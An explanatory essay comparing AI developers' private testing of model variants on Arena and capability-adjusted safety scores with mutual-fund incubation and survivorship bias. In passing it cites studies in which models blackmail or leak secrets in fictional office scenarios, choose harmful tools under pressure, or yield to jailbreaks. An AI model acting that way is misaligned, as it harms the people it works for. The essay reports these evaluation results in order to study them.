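# Selective disclosure of AI model variants, compared with fund incubation and survivorship bias

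## What a capability-adjusted safety score is, and why the set of models matters

Selective disclosure in AI testing means publishing the scores of some versions of a model and withholding the rest. A developer preparing a release usually has several versions to choose from, called model variants, which differ in training or settings. It can score them before release on an outside benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks) or a public leaderboard and keep the results to itself, which is known as private testing. Investment companies do something similar, called incubation, when they run several funds privately and open only some of them to the public. In both industries, outsiders see mainly what the company chose to show, and anyone who studies only the funds or models still on record risks survivorship bias, the error that comes from leaving out the others.

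That error matters particularly for the capability-adjusted safety score, which grades a model's safety against that of other models of similar general ability. Suppose a developer trains eight variants of a chat model, tests them all, finds that they differ in ability and in how often they help with harmful requests, and releases one. An analyst then collects published scores for the released model and thirty models from other companies, plots safety against ability, and fits a line to the points. The released model lies above the line, so the analyst reports that it is safer than expected for its ability. But the analyst fitted the line without the developer's seven unreleased variants or those of the other thirty models. Including them might move the line, and the same model with the same scores might then lie below it.

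### The residual, with five invented models

The reason for adjusting at all is that stronger models often do better on safety tests without anyone having worked on safety. A test of whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, for instance, is partly a test of general knowledge. So the analyst needs a capability score, C: one number for a model's general ability, usually combined from several benchmarks. The analyst then fits the equation

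S = a + bC + u

over a set of models, the reference population. S is a model's safety score, b is the number of safety points that go with one more point of capability, a is the height of the line where C is zero, and u is whatever the line leaves over. Least squares, the usual method, picks the a and b that make the sum of the squared leftovers as small as possible. A model's safety residual is then

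S − (a + bC),

its actual safety score minus the score predicted from its capability. The whole procedure goes by the name of residualization.

Take five invented models:

| Model | Capability C | Safety S | Predicted safety (32 + 0.5C) | Safety residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 40 | 52 | 52 | 0 |
| Birch | 50 | 58 | 57 | +1 |
| Cedar | 60 | 58 | 62 | −4 |
| Elm | 70 | 72 | 67 | +5 |
| Oak | 80 | 70 | 72 | −2 |

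Average capability is 60 and average safety is 62. Multiplying each model's distance from average capability by its distance from average safety and adding the products gives 500. Dividing that by the sum of the squared capability distances, 1,000, gives a slope b of 0.5. The intercept a is 62 − 0.5 × 60 = 32.

The adjustment changes the order. Oak has the second-highest safety score of the five but only the fourth-highest residual, because the line predicts a score of 72 for a model that capable. Birch and Cedar tie at 58 before the adjustment and are five points apart after it. Fitting the line this way makes the residuals average zero across the models used, so a good residual only means that a model scored better than that set predicts for its capability. Elm would still have a residual of +5 if all five models were dangerous.

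Now suppose Cedar's developer had never released it. The other four models average 63 on safety, the line moves up by one point with its slope unchanged, and every remaining residual falls by one. Birch goes from +1 to 0 and Ash from 0 to −1, though nobody has retrained or retested either. (Cedar sits exactly at average capability, which keeps the sum simple; a missing model elsewhere would tilt the line as well.)

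### The same sum for funds

Investors have a similar problem. A fund full of risky shares earns a lot in a rising market whether or not its manager has any skill, so analysts take out the part of the return that comes from market exposure:

R − Rf = α + β(Rm − Rf) + e

Here R is the fund's return, Rf the return on a safe asset such as Treasury bills, Rm the market's return, β how strongly the fund moves with the market, and e the luck of the period. Alpha (α) is the return that remains. If the market beats Treasury bills by 5 percentage points over a year, a fund with a β of 1.2 would beat them by 6 points from market exposure alone. If the fund beats them by 7 points, its alpha is 1 point, ignoring luck.

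When many funds are compared, the terms used to explain their returns correspond to terms in the safety equation. A fund's return above the safe rate corresponds to the safety score S. Its market exposure β corresponds to capability C, since each is the quantity the analyst wants to adjust for. The market's return above the safe rate corresponds to the slope b, since each is the change in the outcome per unit of that quantity. Alpha corresponds to the residual u, not to the intercept a, despite the similar name. The intercept has no real counterpart because a fund with no market exposure should earn the safe rate, which fixes the intercept at zero.

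The market's return comes from an index that exists whether or not a given fund does. When a bad fund closes and drops out of a database, the average alpha in the database rises, but each surviving fund's alpha stays the same. But the analyst has to estimate the slope b from the models themselves, so one missing model can change the residual of every other.

The other difference is that an analyst estimates alpha over many months, so some of the luck ends up in e rather than in alpha. A model often has only one score on a safety benchmark, so luck and lasting quality can't be separated in its residual.

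### Effective robustness, an earlier residual

By 2020, machine learning had a similar measure for image classifiers, the programs that label photographs. Classifiers lose accuracy when the photographs come from a different source than the standard test set, ImageNet, and researchers wanted to know which ones lose least. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is more accurate on the new photographs, but it lost 14 points and the first lost only 5. Accuracy on the standard test confounds the comparison, much as capability confounds a comparison of safety.

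Their remedy was effective robustness, which they defined as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ and acc₂ are the accuracies of model f on the standard and the new photographs, and β (no relation to the β of funds) is the accuracy one would expect on the new photographs from a model with that standard accuracy. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) sets out the computation. One gathers both accuracies for a set of reference models, puts them on the logit scale, ln(x) − ln(1 − x), which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, and fits a straight line. One then reads off the expected accuracy for a new model and sees how far above the line the model lies.

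The careful choice of reference population is worth copying. Taori and colleagues tested 204 models but fitted the line only on the 78 "standard" ones, which had ordinary ImageNet training and no special robustness technique. The line therefore shows how accurate a classifier will be on new photographs if its developers make no special effort at robustness. On the closest copy of ImageNet the fit was nearly perfect, with an r² of 1.00, and on the noisiest of the four datasets in that comparison r² was 0.83. It is hard to find an equivalent of the standard model among chat models, since developers give most of them some safety training, so a line fitted to chat models has no such clear meaning.

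The same study contains two warnings for anyone who borrows the method. The first involves ImageNet-A, a test set made up of photographs that one classifier, ResNet-50, had got wrong. Models weaker than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it and stronger ones improve steeply, so choosing the photographs this way put a bend in the line at exactly that model.

The other warning concerns models trained to resist adversarial attacks. On one video test, they showed an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate under the shift than the models they came from. They sat above the line because their standard accuracy had dropped. A safety residual can mislead in the same way. If the line from the table stays fixed and Oak becomes 20 points less capable and 5 points less safe, its residual rises from −2 to +3.

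### Safetywashing

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) shaped much of the current concern that safety scores may mostly repeat capability scores. The title is their word for passing off gains in capability as gains in safety. For each safety benchmark, they examined how closely the ranking of models on it follows their ranking on general ability.

The capability score combines results from twelve benchmarks, including school mathematics problems (GSM8K), medical examination questions (MedQA) and a broad test of academic knowledge (MMLU). Each benchmark's results were rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. A principal component analysis then found the first component, which is the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. A model's capability score is its position along that component. The component accounted for 70.8% of the variance among chat models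 and 78.3% among base models, which have not had the later training that makes a model an assistant. Chat models' scores ranged from −7.56, for a very small Qwen model, to 4.85, for Mixtral 8x22B Instruct.

They then computed Spearman correlations, which compare rank orders, between this score and each safety benchmark, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer. For chat models, the correlations ranged from −88.6% to 89.2%, almost the whole possible range. Near the top were a test of spotting made-up statements in dialogue (89.2%), the ETHICS test of moral knowledge (82.2%) and TruthfulQA, a test of resisting popular misconceptions (81.2%). The correlation for resistance to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, was −66.8%. The lowest was for WMDP, on which a model scores as safer the less it knows about making weapons. For comparison, the capability benchmarks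 correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues treated anything under 40% as low, and judged around half of the safety benchmarks to be closely tied to capability.

They computed correlations but no safety residuals, and they doubted that adjusting for capability would solve the problem. They pointed out that early research on robustness to corrupted images had proposed metrics that controlled for general ability, but later work drifted back to unadjusted ones. They preferred benchmarks designed to have little to do with capability. Their point about how researchers behave is fair, but it doesn't help someone who already has a benchmark with an 80% correlation with capability and needs to interpret its scores.

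Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models and 27 base models, all with weights that anyone can download. They wanted a diverse set so that no one architecture would skew the results, but eight of the 26 chat models are different sizes of a single family, Qwen 1.5. They left out closed models for technical reasons, mainly because the probabilities that some benchmarks need are hard to get. When they added GPT-4o in an appendix, they had to drop two of the twelve benchmarks, and it scored clearly above all the open models.

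Every model on the list is also one that its developer chose to publish. A correlation across these models partly reflects how companies built and released models up to 2024. If companies put more safety work into their newer and stronger models, safety and capability scores will rise together even if capability contributes nothing to safety.

The study classifies Arena, the public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between paired answers, as an alignment benchmark. This puts Arena on the safety side of the comparison, with a capability correlation of 62.1%. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models under pressure choose harmful tools, instead uses Arena ratings as the measure of capability and reports a correlation with safety of only about 0.10. A high Arena score could therefore enter the equation as S in one analysis and as C in another, with opposite effects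 on the residual.

### What later studies add

Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports the idea of a single capability score. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used factor analysis on 156 models and ten benchmarks, and found that one factor explained 75% of the variance. But constructing such a score can introduce its own selection. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that the Epoch Capabilities Index, a widely used score from the research group Epoch AI, takes each model's highest result on a benchmark across settings such as the amount of thinking allowed.

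Safety is harder than capability to summarise in one number. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) needed three factors to describe eight safety benchmarks: strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and a third they named contextual harm. A single factor explained just 47% of the variance. There is therefore no single S to put into the equation, and a residual is meaningful only for a named benchmark or factor. This analysis used 134 of their original 192 models, because the others lacked a valid score on at least one benchmark.

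Whether safety rises with capability depends on the test. *LPS-Bench* (2026) reports that stronger models plan more safely when they operate a computer. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which measures honesty separately from accuracy, found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) compares models within a family. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on the average harm score, where higher is safer.

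*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks for some safety concepts, including bias and ethics, correlate more closely with capability benchmarks than with each other. It leaves residualizing on the first principal component to future work. The findings held both for models from before October 2024 and for those from after, which is some evidence that the choice of models matters less than one might fear. But both groups contain only released models, so their agreement cannot show whether the findings would hold for unreleased ones.

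*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether the choice of models matters. It ranked models on each measure, regressed the safety ranks on the capability ranks, and analysed the residuals. The capability score was the average of two knowledge tests, and one safety outcome was how often a model avoided blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional office scenarios. Across 21 models, that outcome had a correlation of −0.44 with capability, so more capable models tended to behave worse. Adding 19 more models changed the correlation to −0.16. The 95% interval for the change, −0.25 to +0.78, includes zero, so the shift could be due to chance.

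A second result from Wang and colleagues is harder to dismiss. Two of their safety measures had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but +0.02 across 18 models. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. They also found that, after adjustment for capability, the developer's identity was associated with roughly a third of the variation in safety ranks for the blackmail scenarios and over half for resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into dropping its safeguards). Which companies supply the models, and how many each supplies, can therefore shift the fitted line substantially in samples of the size researchers have.

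### Where models go missing

A model can drop out of the reference population during private testing, at the release decision, or after release. In private testing, such as developers have done on Arena, only the developer sees a variant's score, and outside analysts may never learn that the variant existed. At the release decision, the developer compares its variants and publishes one or a few. The variants left out are unlikely to be a random sample, since the developer can use the scores to choose.

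A developer may also shut off access to a model after releasing it. The model's published scores may stay on record, but outsiders can't run new safety benchmarks on it unless its weights are public. Wang and colleagues and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues both collected their safety scores by querying models over the internet, so neither could include a closed model that its developer had already switched off.

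## How fund companies test funds privately and open the winners

Fund companies, like AI developers, decide which of their products to release, and outsiders know more about how fund companies decide. A fund registered with US regulators must file its returns even if it never opens to the public, so researchers can find at least some of the funds that failed.

*Does Alpha Really Matter?* (Evans, 2009) describes a typical incubation. A fund family, a company that runs many funds, starts several funds with a small amount of seed money from its own accounts or its employees. It runs them until they have a track record, which takes from a few months to several years according to *Investor preference for skewness and the incubation of mutual funds* (Gibson and Finke, 2014). The family then opens some funds to the public and closes the others. The opened funds keep the records they earned in private,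 and the family can advertise those records.

*Van Kampen Investment Advisory Corp. and Alan Sachtleben* (1999) describes one case in unusual detail. It is an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment funds in the United States, against a fund company and its former head of share investments. Van Kampen started its Growth Fund in December 1995 with seed money from itself and its affiliates. For most of 1996 the fund held between $200,000 and $380,000. It returned 61.99% that year, 20 percentage points more than the next-best fund in its category, and the company decided to open it to the public partly because of that return. Between February 3 and March 14, 1997, the fund grew from 14 shareholders to 14,883 and took in about $109 million.

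More than half of the 1996 return came from 31 "hot" initial public offerings, new shares that jump in price as soon as trading begins. The fund bought only 100 to 400 shares in each, which was enough because the fund was so small. Suppose it bought 300 shares at $20 and the price doubled. The $6,000 gain would add 2 percentage points to the return of a $300,000 fund, but only about 0.005 of a point to that of a $110 million fund. Van Kampen's advertisement showed the 61.99% return and the top ranking without mentioning the new shares. The company paid a $100,000 penalty and the executive paid $25,000, neither admitting nor denying the charge that they had misled investors about where the return came from. The SEC did not penalise them for incubating the fund or for advertising its private record.

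### What US regulators allowed

The rules depended on whether the company had registered the fund with the SEC. Some companies first ran an unregistered private account and later converted it into a mutual fund. In a 1995 letter to MassMutual, SEC staff accepted that a converted fund could show the earlier account's performance record. MassMutual had assured them that it managed the funds and the earlier accounts in equivalent ways and had not created the accounts to build a performance record.

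When asked in early 1997 about accounts that a company does create for that purpose, the staff expressed "severe reservation". They thought a company would probably manage the fund differently once it was public, and that showing one incubated fund's returns without those of similar funds that had done worse could mislead investors.

NASD Regulation (1997), the body that reviewed fund advertisements, then asked for comments on whether to discourage incubation. It raised the possibility of requiring companies to disclose that they had run less successful accounts, and of barring them from advertising the private record once the public record was as long. The industry's trade association, the Investment Company Institute, went further. Its *Presentation of Related Performance Information* (1997) urged NASD Regulation never to allow the record of an incubated private account in sales material.

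But it was easier for a company to register a fund at the outset, not market it, and advertise the whole record later if it turned out well. Gibson and Finke call this public incubation, though investors would rarely hear of the fund before it opened. Van Kampen's fund was publicly incubated, since it belonged to a registered trust from the start. In *Star Creation*, Palmiter and Taha point out that the SEC permitted the practice without requiring companies to tell investors how they had chosen the fund, and recommend better disclosure or a ban.

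### Ten funds with no skill

The Growth Fund had help from its new shares, but luck alone can produce an impressive record. Suppose a family starts ten funds and none of the managers has any skill, so every fund's true alpha is zero. Luck moves the measured alpha up or down with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points a year. The first year might give these ten alphas:

+8, +5, +3, +2, +1, −1, −2, −4, −5, −7

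The ten funds' alphas average zero, as they should. The family opens the first fund and closes the other nine, so investors see only a fund with an alpha of 8 points. Its expected alpha for the following year is still zero. If it earns that, its two-year record will average +4 points a year, and an investor might easily mistake half of that for skill that has only slightly faded.

Evans told the Darden School of Business, where he taught, "You take 10 funds, one is going to hit." A fund without skill has a 16% chance of an alpha of 5 points or more in one year. If the luck of ten such funds is independent, the chance that at least one reaches that alpha is 82%.

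On average, the best of ten funds is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, or 7.7 points in this example. A longer evaluation period reduces this gap, because good and bad years partly cancel. Over three years, the standard deviation of the average yearly alpha falls to 2.9 points, and the best of ten averages 4.4. If the family instead picks riskier shares and the standard deviation due to luck doubles to 10 points a year, the best fund's expected one-year alpha doubles to about 15 points, while the average stays at zero. The losses fall on seed money in funds that the family will close anyway.

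Gibson and Finke found that incubated funds with more skewed returns at launch attracted more money from investors. Skewness is high when a fund has occasional very large gains, much like a lottery ticket. The result gives fund families a motive to choose shares with lottery-like returns, but it doesn't prove that they chose them deliberately.

### The advantage and its disappearance

*Mutual Fund Incubation* (Evans, 2010) measured the effect of incubation on fund returns in general, covering 1996 to 2005. According to the Darden School, almost 25% of new funds in that period were incubated.

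Researchers can identify incubated funds by checking when each fund got its ticker, the short code that identifies it in price listings. A fund that is open to the public has a ticker, but an incubating fund usually doesn't, so a long gap between a fund's start and the creation of its ticker suggests incubation. Gibson and Finke, drawing on Evans's use of these dates, classified funds with a gap of at least 12 months as incubated. They found 389 among 1,698 funds, or 22.9%. This method finds only the incubated funds that opened, because a fund that closes in private normally never gets a ticker.

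For the 2009 paper, Evans also used ownership to identify incubated funds. He looked for funds that reached two commercial databases some time after they started, then checked whether the family had owned more than 25% of the fund in the meantime. Putnam, for example, owned all of its Research Fund in August 1995 and remained a principal shareholder until 1998. Owning a new fund outright is normal, but the long delay in reaching the databases and the continued ownership together marked this one as incubated. To find funds that had closed without opening to the public, Evans searched the SEC filings of families that had opened an incubated fund.

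In the 2010 study, funds in incubation outperformed non-incubated funds by 3.5% after adjustment for risk, and they attracted more money when they opened. The outperformance disappeared after opening. According to the Darden School's account, incubation overstated alphas by 0.84% when funds are weighted equally regardless of size. This is close to what simple arithmetic would suggest, since an average is 0.875 points too high if a quarter of the funds in it are each 3.5 points too high.

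Gibson and Finke found a similar drop. The incubated funds they studied returned 0.55% a month before opening and 0.37% afterwards, while the funds' average size grew from $18 million to $89 million. These are raw returns, so some of the drop could reflect a weaker market in the later months.

Luck is the obvious explanation for the funds' early lead, but running privately also has real advantages. The manager never has to sell shares to repay outside investors. Palmiter and Taha note that some companies also subsidise funds during incubation and stop when they open. A lucky fund would probably lose its lead in another year of private running, while a subsidised one would keep it until opening. Comparing returns before and after opening, as these studies do, can't separate luck from subsidies, which is a problem for anyone trying to correct the record.

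### Why filtering by size fails

Databases often include the private returns of funds that later opened, which biases performance estimates. Evans found that filtering returns by the fund's age or ticker date removes this bias, but dropping small funds does not.

Incubating funds are usually small, but a size filter can't cleanly separate them from public funds, because many public funds are also small and some incubating funds are larger. Incubated funds averaged $18 million before opening, so a cutoff of $10 million would let many private returns through. A higher cutoff would remove more public funds, which could make the bias worse. Some public funds are small because poor returns have kept investors away, so dropping them removes bad records and raises the average return again.

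An age filter instead drops the first few years of every fund's returns, say three. It removes every incubation period shorter than that, however much seed money the family put in. It also discards the early returns of funds that were public from their first day. A ticker-date filter keeps those returns because it drops only returns from before the fund got its ticker, but the researcher needs to know that date. The ticker data that Gibson and Finke used began only in January 1999.

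Neither filter brings back the closed funds. It may seem odd that the bias goes away while they are still missing, but the family made its choice on the private returns, and those are what the filter removes. In the ten-fund example, dropping the first year takes out the +8 and leaves a fund with an expected alpha of zero, which is the truth about all ten. (For a model, the nearest equivalent is to ignore the scores that the developer used to choose it and test it afresh.)

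The result is this clear only because the example assumes that managers have no skill. If some managers were more skilled, the opened funds would on average do better than the closed ones, even in later years. The filtered returns would then be a fair measure of the opened funds but would still overstate the performance of all the funds the family had started.

### Choosing on total return

The size of the bias in alpha also depends on what the family looks at when it chooses which funds to open. In the 2009 paper, Evans compared two groups of incubated funds, 172 that opened and 55 that closed. The table gives each group's average return during incubation.

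| Measure, % a month | Opened | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Total return | 1.310 | 0.176 |
| Return minus the average for funds with the same investment objective | 0.302 | −0.011 |
| Alpha, adjusted for the market | 0.428 | 0.275 |
| Alpha, adjusted for the market and three other factors | 0.313 | 0.123 |

The gap in total return is more than 13 percentage points a year, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than 0.1% of the time. None of the other gaps is statistically significant. Evans then used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a fund opening from several variables at once. He estimated that an extra 1% of total return raised that probability by 8 to 11%, depending on which measure of alpha he included. Alpha itself had no detectable effect.

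There is less evidence about alpha than about total return. Evans could calculate the two factor-adjusted alphas only for funds with at least 12 months of returns, and only 20 of the closed funds had that many. The opened funds did better on all four measures, by more than 2 percentage points a year in the last row. With only 20 closed funds, a real difference of that size could easily go undetected. So it seems safe to conclude that families paid more attention to total return, but not that they ignored alpha.

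Fund families could certainly measure alpha. The same paper found that they promoted managers with high alphas and demoted those with low ones, while total return made no difference to either decision. Evans argues that families used total return to decide which funds to sell because they knew many of their customers bought on that basis.

Choosing on total return can lead a family to open the wrong fund by its own standards. Suppose the market beats Treasury bills by 20 points in a year. One incubating fund has a β of 1.4 and an alpha of −2, so it beats Treasury bills by 1.4 × 20 − 2 = 26 points. Another has a β of 0.8 and an alpha of +3, so it beats them by 0.8 × 20 + 3 = 19 points. The family opens the first fund. Its advertised return looks excellent, but an analyst who adjusts for market exposure will find a negative alpha that the selection did not inflate.

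Over many such choices, families will also open some funds whose alphas were lucky, since luck raises total return. But choosing on total return also favors funds with high market exposure, so the opened funds' alphas are less inflated than their total returns. An analyst who assumed that families chose purely on alpha would correct too much. Similarly, the bias in an AI model's safety residual depends on whether the developer chose the variant for ability or for safety.

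### Released funds with poor records

Fund families also open some funds that performed poorly in incubation. Shirley and Stark (2016), in *Why Do Fund Families Release Underperforming Incubated Mutual Funds?*, studied 3,610 US funds invested in domestic shares, from 1999 to September 2014, and classified 817 of them (22.6%) as incubated. The average incubated fund outperformed by up to 3.41% a year, which is close to Evans's figure. But the families also released 354 funds (43% of the 817) that had trailed the average fund with the same investment objective during incubation.

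If families opened only the best of every ten funds, far fewer than 43% of released funds would have poor records. Among funds without skill, the best of ten would have a poor record only when all ten did, which happens about once in a thousand times. The better of two would have one a quarter of the time. With no selection on performance, roughly half of released funds would have poor records, and 43% is not much below that.

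Milder selection fits the evidence better. If the family in the ten-fund example opened its best eight funds, three of the eight (38%) would have negative alphas, and the eight would average +1.5 instead of the +8 from opening only one. About three in four funds in Evans's 2009 sample opened (172 of 227), which also suggests milder selection. However, he may have missed some closed funds because he searched only among families that had opened at least one fund. A few spectacular records like the Growth Fund's could keep the average high even if many opened funds had done badly.

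Shirley and Stark found that families tended to release a fund with a poor record when its category was drawing in large amounts of money and when its relative risk was low. A family earns fees on whatever it manages, so if investors are putting a lot of money into funds that buy small companies, the family may benefit from offering one even if its record is poor. Evans had also found, in two of his three regressions, that families were more likely to open a fund when money was flowing into its category.

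Shirley and Stark found that the underperforming funds had spent longer in incubation and that fund families released strong performers sooner. They take this as a sign that families open a fund while it is outperforming, before its good luck ends.

Choosing when to open a fund can bias its record even if the family has only one fund and never closes it. Suppose the fund has no skill, and the family checks its total alpha at the end of each year for three years and opens it the first time the total is positive. The family has a 69% chance of getting a positive record to advertise, compared with 50% if it had to open the fund after exactly one year. Counting closed funds would not detect this, since there are none. A ticker-date filter would still remove the bias, because every return that influenced the timing came before the opening.

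## How developers test model variants privately on Arena

AI developers can also build up a record in private, using votes instead of the months or years of returns a fund needs. The best-known place to do this is Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started in 2023 and which has also been called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, and the site shows answers from two models side by side without naming the models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how the visitor can continue the conversation before choosing the better answer, declaring a tie or rejecting both. The site reveals the names only after the visitor votes. The site chooses the two models for each of these "battles".

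Voters don't know which model wrote each answer they judge, so Arena can mix an unreleased variant in with the public models, and the votes on it are as informative as the votes on any other model.

### From votes to a score

Arena could simply rank models by the share of battles they win, but then a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look better than it is. It uses the Bradley-Terry model instead, which also serves to rate players in sports and online games. Each model i has a strength βᵢ, and the probability that a voter prefers model i to model j is

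P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ)).

Arena looks for the model strengths under which the votes it received are most probable. It then multiplies each strength by a constant and adds a starting value, which gives scores that look like chess ratings. On the usual chess scale, a model with a 400-point lead has ten-to-one odds of winning a battle. A 100-point lead means winning 64% of battles, and a 20-point lead means winning 53%.

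Suppose model X beats model Y in 64 of 100 battles. The best-fitting difference in strength is ln(64/36), or about 0.58, which converts to 100 points. If Y beats a third model, Z, by the same margin, X is 200 points above Z, and the formula predicts that X would win 76% of their battles, even if the two have never been paired. A private variant therefore gets a score on the same scale as every public model after battles against only some of them, and its developer can see where it would rank on the public leaderboard.

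The scores are fairly noisy at first. After 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, ignoring ties, the standard error is about 11 points, so the 95% interval extends about 22 points either way. Arena accounts for this by setting a model's rank to one plus the number of models that are clearly better, so models with overlapping intervals can share a rank.

The method also assumes that the battles are a fair sample. Arena includes some models in more battles than others and reweights the votes to compensate. This reweighting can't correct for a developer choosing which variant's score to make public.

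### A private test from start to finish

Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (version dated April 30, 2026), describes how Arena tests unreleased models. A model counts as unreleased if outsiders can neither download its weights nor use it through a public service or API. Arena enters each variant in battles under its own anonymous label and keeps it there until its rating settles, which takes at least 1,000 votes, "or until the model provider withdraws it". Arena then reports the results privately to the developer and removes the variant from the site. The policy lets every developer test several variants of a model before release, as long as Arena's systems have the capacity.

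The steps were much the same under an earlier policy. According to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, the private report contained the rating and samples of up to 20% of the votes.

Once Arena begins testing a public model, nobody can pause or stop the test, and Arena will publish the score. A developer that releases a model before testing it therefore can't keep the score private, while one that tests first can still decide which variant to release.

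A developer doesn't have to ask Arena to hide a bad score. Arena publishes scores only for models that the public can use, so the developer can keep the score private by not releasing the variant. LMArena justified the rule by saying that people should be able to try a ranked model and check the result. That is a sensible reason, since a leaderboard full of models that nobody can use would be of little help to most readers.

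If the developer releases the variant, Arena can base its first public score on votes from the private test, marking the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. An incubated fund similarly opens to the public with the record it earned in private.

Arena promises that every battle will include at least one public model and that at least 20% of battles will be between public models only. Up to 80% of battles could therefore include a private variant.

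### How an audit counted the variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed count of each developer's private tests. Eight of its thirteen authors worked at Cohere or its research arm, Cohere Labs, and had a stake in the matter because Cohere's models compete on Arena. They disclose this and say the study grew out of Cohere's experience there. In late 2024 they noticed that one of their models, Aya Expanse, seemed to be getting fewer battles than its commercial rivals. They asked Arena about it that November and learned in the discussions that some developers were testing several variants privately.

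The audit drew on about 2 million battles and covered 243 public models from 42 developers. Arena appeared to remove private battles before sharing its data, so Singh and colleagues could not use those records to count private variants. To find the variants on the site itself, they ran a script between January and March 2025 that opened Arena in a browser and took part in 5,864 battles.

The script asked the two models "Who are you?" and, in some battles, told them to reply with only a name and who had trained them. It then asked a question so easy that both answers should be equally good, such as what the capital of England is, and voted for a tie. After the vote, the site displayed each model's name or, for a private variant, its codename. Arena discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity, so the script should not have changed any model's score.

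Singh and colleagues assigned a codename to a company when the model consistently named that company as its maker. The evidence was strong for some variants. "Kronus" identified itself as Meta's Llama 73 times, and "enigma" named Google 220 times. The evidence was weak for others, such as "raspberry", which usually declined to answer but named Amazon three times. A few attributions rest on a single reply. Models can also be wrong about who made them. Several codenamed entries claimed to come from OpenAI or Google but were part of a research project run by Arena. Singh and colleagues recognized these entries from their codenames, but they may have missed other false claims.

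The table shows what they found for six developers. The last column counts the public models that the script met in the same months.

| Developer | Private variants, main board | Further private variants, vision board | Public models, both boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 27 | 16 | 3 |
| Google | 10 | 0 | 15 |
| Amazon | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Cohere | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Anthropic | 0 | 0 | 5 |

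In March, Singh and colleagues sampled the vision board, which ranks models on prompts that include images, with about 500 extra battles. Nvidia had two private variants, and xAI, Alibaba, Reka and StepFun had one each. The audit found no private variants from academic labs. Singh and colleagues counted 64 private models from ten developers, although the variants in their list add up to 75. They could not trace another 14 to any developer.

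Meta stands out for testing 43 variants privately while the script recorded only three of its public models. Its tests on the main board came shortly before it released the Llama 4 family of models in April 2025.

Meta's 27 variants may have been candidates for different releases, since Llama 4 included more than one model. Some may have been successive versions of the same model, with each replacing the last, and seven had the codenames "unicorn-engine-1" to "unicorn-engine-7". The count therefore does not establish best-of-27 selection, in which Meta would have tested 27 versions of one model and published the highest scorer. The script also had no access to the private scores, so it established that Meta had many variants to choose from but not how Meta chose among them.

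The count is more likely to be too low for the other developers. The script ran for only three months and sampled a small share of battles, so it could easily miss a variant that was on the site for a few days. A company that launched nothing that spring would also have had little reason to test. Singh and colleagues warn that the period may make Meta look more unusual than it was.

Singh and colleagues suspect that the practice was older. On November 14, 2024, an experimental version of Google's Gemini reached the top of the leaderboard. A new version of OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o displaced it on November 20, and another experimental Gemini took the lead back the next day. They think Google could hardly have led twice in one week without testing several variants at once. That seems likely, but we can't tell from two leading scores how many variants Google held back.

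Arena has published a larger total of its own, reporting that by April 27, 2025, its users had evaluated more than 400 public models and taken part in more than 300 pre-release tests. That is about three private tests for every four public models, so private testing was already routine. Arena did not break the tests down by developer. It also did not report how many of the tested variants were later released, so readers cannot calculate what share of the scores stayed private.

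### Whether every developer had the same access

Singh and colleagues concluded that Arena had an unstated policy of letting a few preferred companies test many variants. Arena rejected this in a published reply. It wrote that it had published its rules for testing unreleased models on March 1, 2024, and that any developer could submit as many public and private variants as it liked, provided Arena had the capacity. Arena said large companies tested more variants because they built more models.

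There is independent evidence that private testing was not secret. On April 30, 2024, a year before the audit, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2024) quoted the part of Arena's policy that lets developers test unreleased models anonymously. That passage does not mention testing several variants at once. In its reply to the audit, Arena promised that a future version of the policy would "explicitly state" that every developer may do this, which suggests that the existing version did not. A small lab that read the policy in 2024 could have learned that Arena offered private tests, but probably not that it could enter ten variants and release one.

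Arena also pointed out that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as companies such as xAI or OpenAI. This shows that Cohere could get tests when it asked. But Cohere had never submitted a private variant before the study, and it entered at least some of the nine to measure the benefit of private testing. The comparison also leaves out Meta and Google, the two companies with the most private variants in the audit.

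Arena's figures also provide a check on the audit. The audit's script found six Cohere variants, while Arena counted nine. Arena's comparison implies about three to five tests each for OpenAI and xAI, while the script found three for OpenAI and one for xAI. Arena's count covers a slightly longer period, which may explain some of the gap, but the figures are consistent with the audit having missed some variants.

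The disagreement seems to me to be mostly about what equal access means.

The audit shows that some companies knew how much private testing they could do, while others, including Cohere, found out by asking. It does not show Arena turning any developer away.

Developers that test more variants also collect more data. Arena sends each user's prompt to the model that will answer it, so a company that runs its own model receives every prompt sent to that model. Singh and colleagues report that Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when it went from one private variant to three.

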